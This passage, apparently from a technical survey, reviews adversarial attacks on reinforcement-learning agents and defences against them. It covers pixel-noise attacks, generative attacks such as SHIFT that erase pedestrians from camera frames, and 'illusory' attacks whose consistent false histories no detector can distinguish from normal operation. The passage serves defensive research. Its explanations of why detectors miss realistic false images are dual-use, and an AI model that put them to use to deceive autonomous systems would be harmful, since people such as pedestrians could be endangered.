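The policy therefore both learns from and acts on reconstructed frames. SA-DQN, by contrast, computes its action values from true frames during training but has to act on perturbed ones.

The next table shows average scores over ten games under PA-AD, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to find harmful pixel noise. The fast version of DP-DQN uses a diffusion model that needs fewer denoising steps.

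| Policy | Pong, clean | Pong, noise up to 15/255 | Freeway, clean | Freeway, noise up to 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | −20.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN, fast version | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 |

DP-DQN was trained only against noise of up to 1/255 but handled noise 15 times as large. The tradeoff was a somewhat lower clean score, especially in Freeway.

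Nearly all the protection in Pong came from the diffusion model. An ordinary DQN that acted on a single denoised frame scored 18.8 under the same attack, close to the full method's 19.3. When Sun and Zheng kept the cautious rule but replaced the reconstructed frames with random images near the observation, the score was −21.

### Why a realistic false image survives

Pixel noise produces images that the game or camera would almost never produce. A diffusion model trained on clean frames moves such an image back towards realistic ones, and the nearest realistic image usually shows the true scene. The model does not correct a false image of an empty crosswalk, because that image is already realistic.

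History could in principle reveal the deception, and DMBP does use history. But it has to weigh history against the current image. A well-trained model of this kind draws its estimate of the true state s roughly from

p(s | o, h) ∝ p(s | h) · p(o | s)

where o is the observation and h is the history. The first factor is how likely s is after the recent frames and actions. The second is how likely the assumed noise would be to turn s into o.

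Suppose that a pedestrian covers 40 pixels, each differing from the road behind by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the model assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. If an attacker shifts each of these pixels by 0.06 towards the colour of the road, the image is still much closer to the occupied crosswalk than to the empty one. The second factor is then about e³⁸⁰ times as large for the occupied crosswalk, so the model restores the pedestrian.

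If the attacker erases the pedestrian, the same factor favours the empty crosswalk by e⁵⁰⁰ to 1. Even if the history makes it a million times more likely that the pedestrian is still there, this contributes a factor of only about e¹⁴, so the model keeps the false image.

The history would carry more weight if the model's assumed noise were stronger. With a standard deviation of 1, the image favours the empty crosswalk by only about 150 to 1, and the history outweighs it. But the model would then miss a real pedestrian who stepped out unexpectedly, if the probability of this given the history was less than about 1 in 150. No setting avoids both errors as long as the camera is the only source of observations.

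DP-DQN's worst-case rule does not help here either. It selects actions for the worst case among the reconstructed frames, so if all of them show an empty crosswalk, the worst case does too. In the SHIFT experiments, DP-DQN often did no better than DMBP, which has no such rule.

### Checking for jumps between frames

A detector only has to raise an alarm, not recover the true image. Sun and colleagues tested two detectors in Freeway that use the Wasserstein distance between the brightness patterns of consecutive frames to find unusual changes.

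The median detector records this distance in normal play and calculates its median and its typical deviation from the median. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds the median by five typical deviations for three frames in a row. The other detector, CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations over time. In its usual form, it updates a running total

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is how far the current distance lies above normal and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. It raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. With an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 3, which Sun and colleagues used, a deviation of 2 in every frame triggers an alarm at the seventh frame, while a deviation of 1.4 never does.

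| Change to the frames | Both detectors |
|---|---|
| Noise up to 15/255, four attacks | Detected |
| Noise up to 1/255, MinBest attack | Detected |
| Noise up to 1/255, PGD and PA-AD attacks | Missed |
| Rotation by 1 degree | Missed |
| Shift by 1 pixel | Missed |
| SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I | Missed |

Unsurprisingly, they missed rotations and shifts. Rotating every frame by the same angle leaves the difference between consecutive frames almost the same. The distance also barely changes when a small object vanishes.

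Sun and colleagues report only whether each detector raised an alarm, not how often it raised false alarms in normal play. A detector with a lower threshold might catch SHIFT but could also raise a false alarm whenever a real car enters the picture.

### Detecting generated images

DIRE, a detector from image forensics, tests whether a diffusion model made an image. It adds noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and measures the difference between the result and the original. A generated image usually changes little because it already fits what the model has learned, while a real image changes more because it contains details that the model doesn't reproduce exactly.

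Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on these differences, using clean game frames and frames that a diffusion model generated without any attack. The table shows how many frames the classifier labeled as generated.

| Game | Ordinary generated frames | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Freeway | 95.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The classifier therefore recognised generated frames in general but missed almost all of those from SHIFT. The results do not include the share of real frames it wrongly flagged. If that was also about 4%, an alarm would be no more likely for a SHIFT frame than for a real one, and a camera running at 30 frames a second would cause more than one false alarm every second. Sun and colleagues call this an initial investigation. Training the classifier on SHIFT's images might have improved it, but they did not do this.

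Even a perfect detector of generated images would miss attacks that use real ones. An attacker could replay a real recording of the same street from a time when it was empty. Images of the adversarial mustard bottle of Lee and colleagues would also pass, because the camera did photograph the bottle.

### False histories that no test can detect

In *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022) argued that an agent with a model of its environment can easily detect small perturbations, because the observations don't follow from its actions. In a small grid world, for example, an attack that shifted the agent's observed position only once made the agent appear to jump between cells. An *illusory attack* instead replaces the whole sequence of observations with one that obeys the environment's rules.

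In the strictest case, which a later version of the paper calls a perfect illusory attack, the agent's observations and actions have exactly the same probabilities as in normal operation:

D(P_normal ‖ P_attack) = 0

Here P is the distribution over complete histories, and D is the KL divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Any detector raises an alarm for some histories and not others. If each history is as likely with the attack as without it, an alarm is too, so no detector can do better than guessing.

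Franzmeyer and colleagues built such attacks for four simulated control tasks. In one, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the pole is as likely to start leaning left as right. The attack shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting state. It then simulates how the mirrored pole would respond to the agent's actions and shows the agent the result, so the agent balances the simulated pole and the real one falls.

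The attacked policies were trained with PPO and received a few sensor readings, not images. The detector combined a learned model of normal behaviour with CUSUM and was tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. The near-illusory attack keeps each perturbation within a limit and allows small inconsistencies. The percentages in the table show how often the detector raised an alarm.

| Task | Normal return | Ordinary adversarial attack | Near-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
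|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The detector was thus nearly perfect against the ordinary attack but useless against the other two. Ten university students did no better. They watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether the system was behaving as it had in an introductory video. They said it was not in 34% of normal videos, 81% of those with the ordinary attack and 32% of those with the near-illusory attack.

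Detection still had some value, because attacks that had to stay undetected did less damage. In three of the four tasks, the illusory attacks were clearly less harmful than the ordinary attack, and in Hopper the perfect illusory attack left the policy with 71% of its normal return. In another grid world, the attack had no effect from one starting position, because no consistent sequence of false observations would have led the agent into the lava.

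A perfect illusory attack requires an exact model of the environment and control over every observation. Sun and colleagues note that the method does not scale to images. SHIFT-I is designed for the same purpose but uses a learned diffusion model, so its sequences are only approximately consistent. A better detector may be able to find the flaws, although better generative models would produce fewer of them.

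### Information from outside the attacked channel

The argument about perfect illusory attacks fails if the agent receives information the attacker cannot change, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call *realism feedback*. Their example is a rescue robot with a camera that an attacker can manipulate and internal accelerometers that the attacker cannot reach. The false images then have to agree with the accelerometer readings as well as with each other.

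Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that uses two coloured landmarks to find an invisible goal. An attacker who could alter only where the landmarks appeared in the agent's view shifted both in the same direction, and the agent walked to the wrong cell. But the shift changed the landmarks' distances from the walls, so an agent that checked those distances could have noticed the attack and navigated by the walls instead. They did not train such an agent.

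An independent sensor helps only if it measures what the attacker has falsified. When SHIFT-I makes it look as if a car has already passed a crosswalk, a wheel sensor can reveal that the car has not travelled far enough. A wheel sensor doesn't help when SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian from the image, because the car's apparent movement is still correct. The car then needs radar or another sensor that can detect people.

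Even one true image can be enough to defend against SHIFT-I if it arrives before the attack has succeeded. A camera that cryptographically signs and numbers its frames would be a stronger defense, because a program between the camera and the policy could not replace a frame or replay an old one without being detected. This protects only the connection, so a deceptive object in front of the lens could still fool the policy.

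Most evidence that a second sensor helps comes from tests of ordinary changes rather than attacks. In the LIBERO-Plus tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT, a policy trained by imitation, coped far better with a moved external camera when it also had a wrist camera that the test did not alter. An attacker, however, may target both sensors, and Franzmeyer and colleagues list published attacks on laser scanners and on systems that combine several sensors. Two cameras are also not independent if they send their images through the same compromised computer.

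The policy also has to learn what to do when the sensors disagree. If the camera and radar always agree in training, the policy can reach the highest return by using the camera alone. If one or the other is wrong in some training episodes, it can earn a higher return by using both.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

An agent can also predict the result of its action and compare the prediction with what it then observes. An early method by Lin and colleagues (2017) predicts the next frame from past frames and actions, then checks whether the policy would act differently on the predicted and observed frames. This can reveal pixel noise, but a consistent sequence of false frames passes the check because each frame matches the prediction made from the earlier ones.

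Comparing predicted and actual outcomes is more useful if the agent learns the actual outcome through a channel other than the perturbed observations. Havens and colleagues (2018) compared the reward an agent received with the return it had predicted from its action values, assuming that the attacker could not alter the reward. In Pong, an agent could detect SHIFT-I this way if it seemed to be winning on the screen while its true score fell. A robot arm could close its gripper where the image shows a mug and check whether the force sensor in its fingers registers contact.

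Such checks take effect only after the action. That is acceptable when a failed grasp wastes a few seconds, but not when a car could hit a hidden pedestrian. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore suggest policies that probe their surroundings for information before committing to an action. For instance, a car could slow down early to give a second sensor more time.

### Fallback actions and the cost of false alarms

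After an alarm, an agent that knows which sensor is wrong can ignore it and estimate its readings from the other sensors. Yang and Xu tested DMBP for this by hiding one to five of the 11 or 17 readings their policies normally received. For policies trained on recordings of mixed quality, DMBP estimated the missing readings well enough that performance fell only slightly. This only works if the other readings are informative, so it doesn't help a policy whose only sensor is the camera under attack.

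When a detector flags an observation as false, the agent can switch to an action that does not depend on the image. In Freeway, this can work better than sophisticated reconstruction. According to Sun and Zheng, an agent that always moves forward scores about 21, while the reconstruction methods DMBP and DP-DQN scored between 7 and 19 under the SHIFT-I attack. But a DQN with accurate images scores 34, so the agent should switch only when the detector is reliable.

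Which fallback is safe depends on the task. A robot arm can usually stop, unless it is holding something over a person. A car can brake before a crosswalk, but stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. No fixed action is safe for a system that falls over without constant correction, such as the pole in CartPole, so the agent needs a second sensor to keep it balanced.

False alarms determine whether the switch is worthwhile. If a detector catches 90% of attacks, raises a false alarm at 3% of unattacked crosswalks, and attackers strike at one crosswalk in 10,000, the car will have about 300 false alarms for each correct alarm. The earlier example had penalties of 1 for braking and 100 for a collision. With those penalties and a pedestrian at one crosswalk in ten, braking after an alarm lowers the average penalty only if attackers erase pedestrians at more than about one crosswalk in 3,300.

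Below that rate, a worst-case requirement can still justify the fallback, because the attacker chooses when to attack. The builder can also use a milder response. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping, so the car can do it on weaker evidence. An attacker might also provoke false alarms to keep the car from moving, and a requirement should count that as a failure too.

### Training on realistic false images

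SHIFT was tested against five defences, none of which had trained on its images, and Sun and colleagues did not train a policy on those images either. They fine-tuned DMBP on rotated and shifted frames, which still contain the ball and both paddles, so the model can learn to undo the change. But an image from which SHIFT has erased a pedestrian may contain no trace of one.

Training on such images could still teach a policy caution, such as braking at crosswalks that look empty, though this would cause many needless stops. The training could also teach the policy to use memory, for example to keep braking when a pedestrian who was in the middle of the road half a second ago disappears.

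Sun and Zheng provide some evidence that caution and memory work better together than alone. In their grid world, the agent must find gold and avoid a bomb. Its observation is a position, so most false observations are also valid positions. Their method for this setting, BP-DQN, uses a recurrent network to estimate several possible true positions from past observations and actions, then applies the cautious rule. Under an attack that could move the observed position by up to 0.5, BP-DQN scored 176, compared with 46 for the recurrent estimate alone and −71 for the cautious rule alone. Scores varied widely over the ten episodes, but the full method's lead is large.

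This attack could move the position only a limited distance, which kept the set of possible positions small. It also was not designed to mislead the agent's memory, and Sun and Zheng call designing such an attack an open problem. They suggest that an attacker who changes both pixels and content would make it necessary to combine the recurrent estimate with the diffusion model for images, but they did not combine the two.

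Memory of earlier frames does not protect a policy against an attack that hides a pedestrian if the attack begins before the pedestrian comes into view, because the policy has then received no frame that shows the pedestrian. Training also cannot teach the policy to distinguish an attacked episode from a normal one if their observation histories are identical, so the policy can at best learn the response that works best across both cases.

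Training may also appear to work better than it does. A network could learn to recognise faint traces of the diffusion model that made its training images, and fail when an attacker uses a different one. A fair test would therefore use false images from a different generator. It would also let the attacker adapt to the newly trained policy and every detector that protects it.
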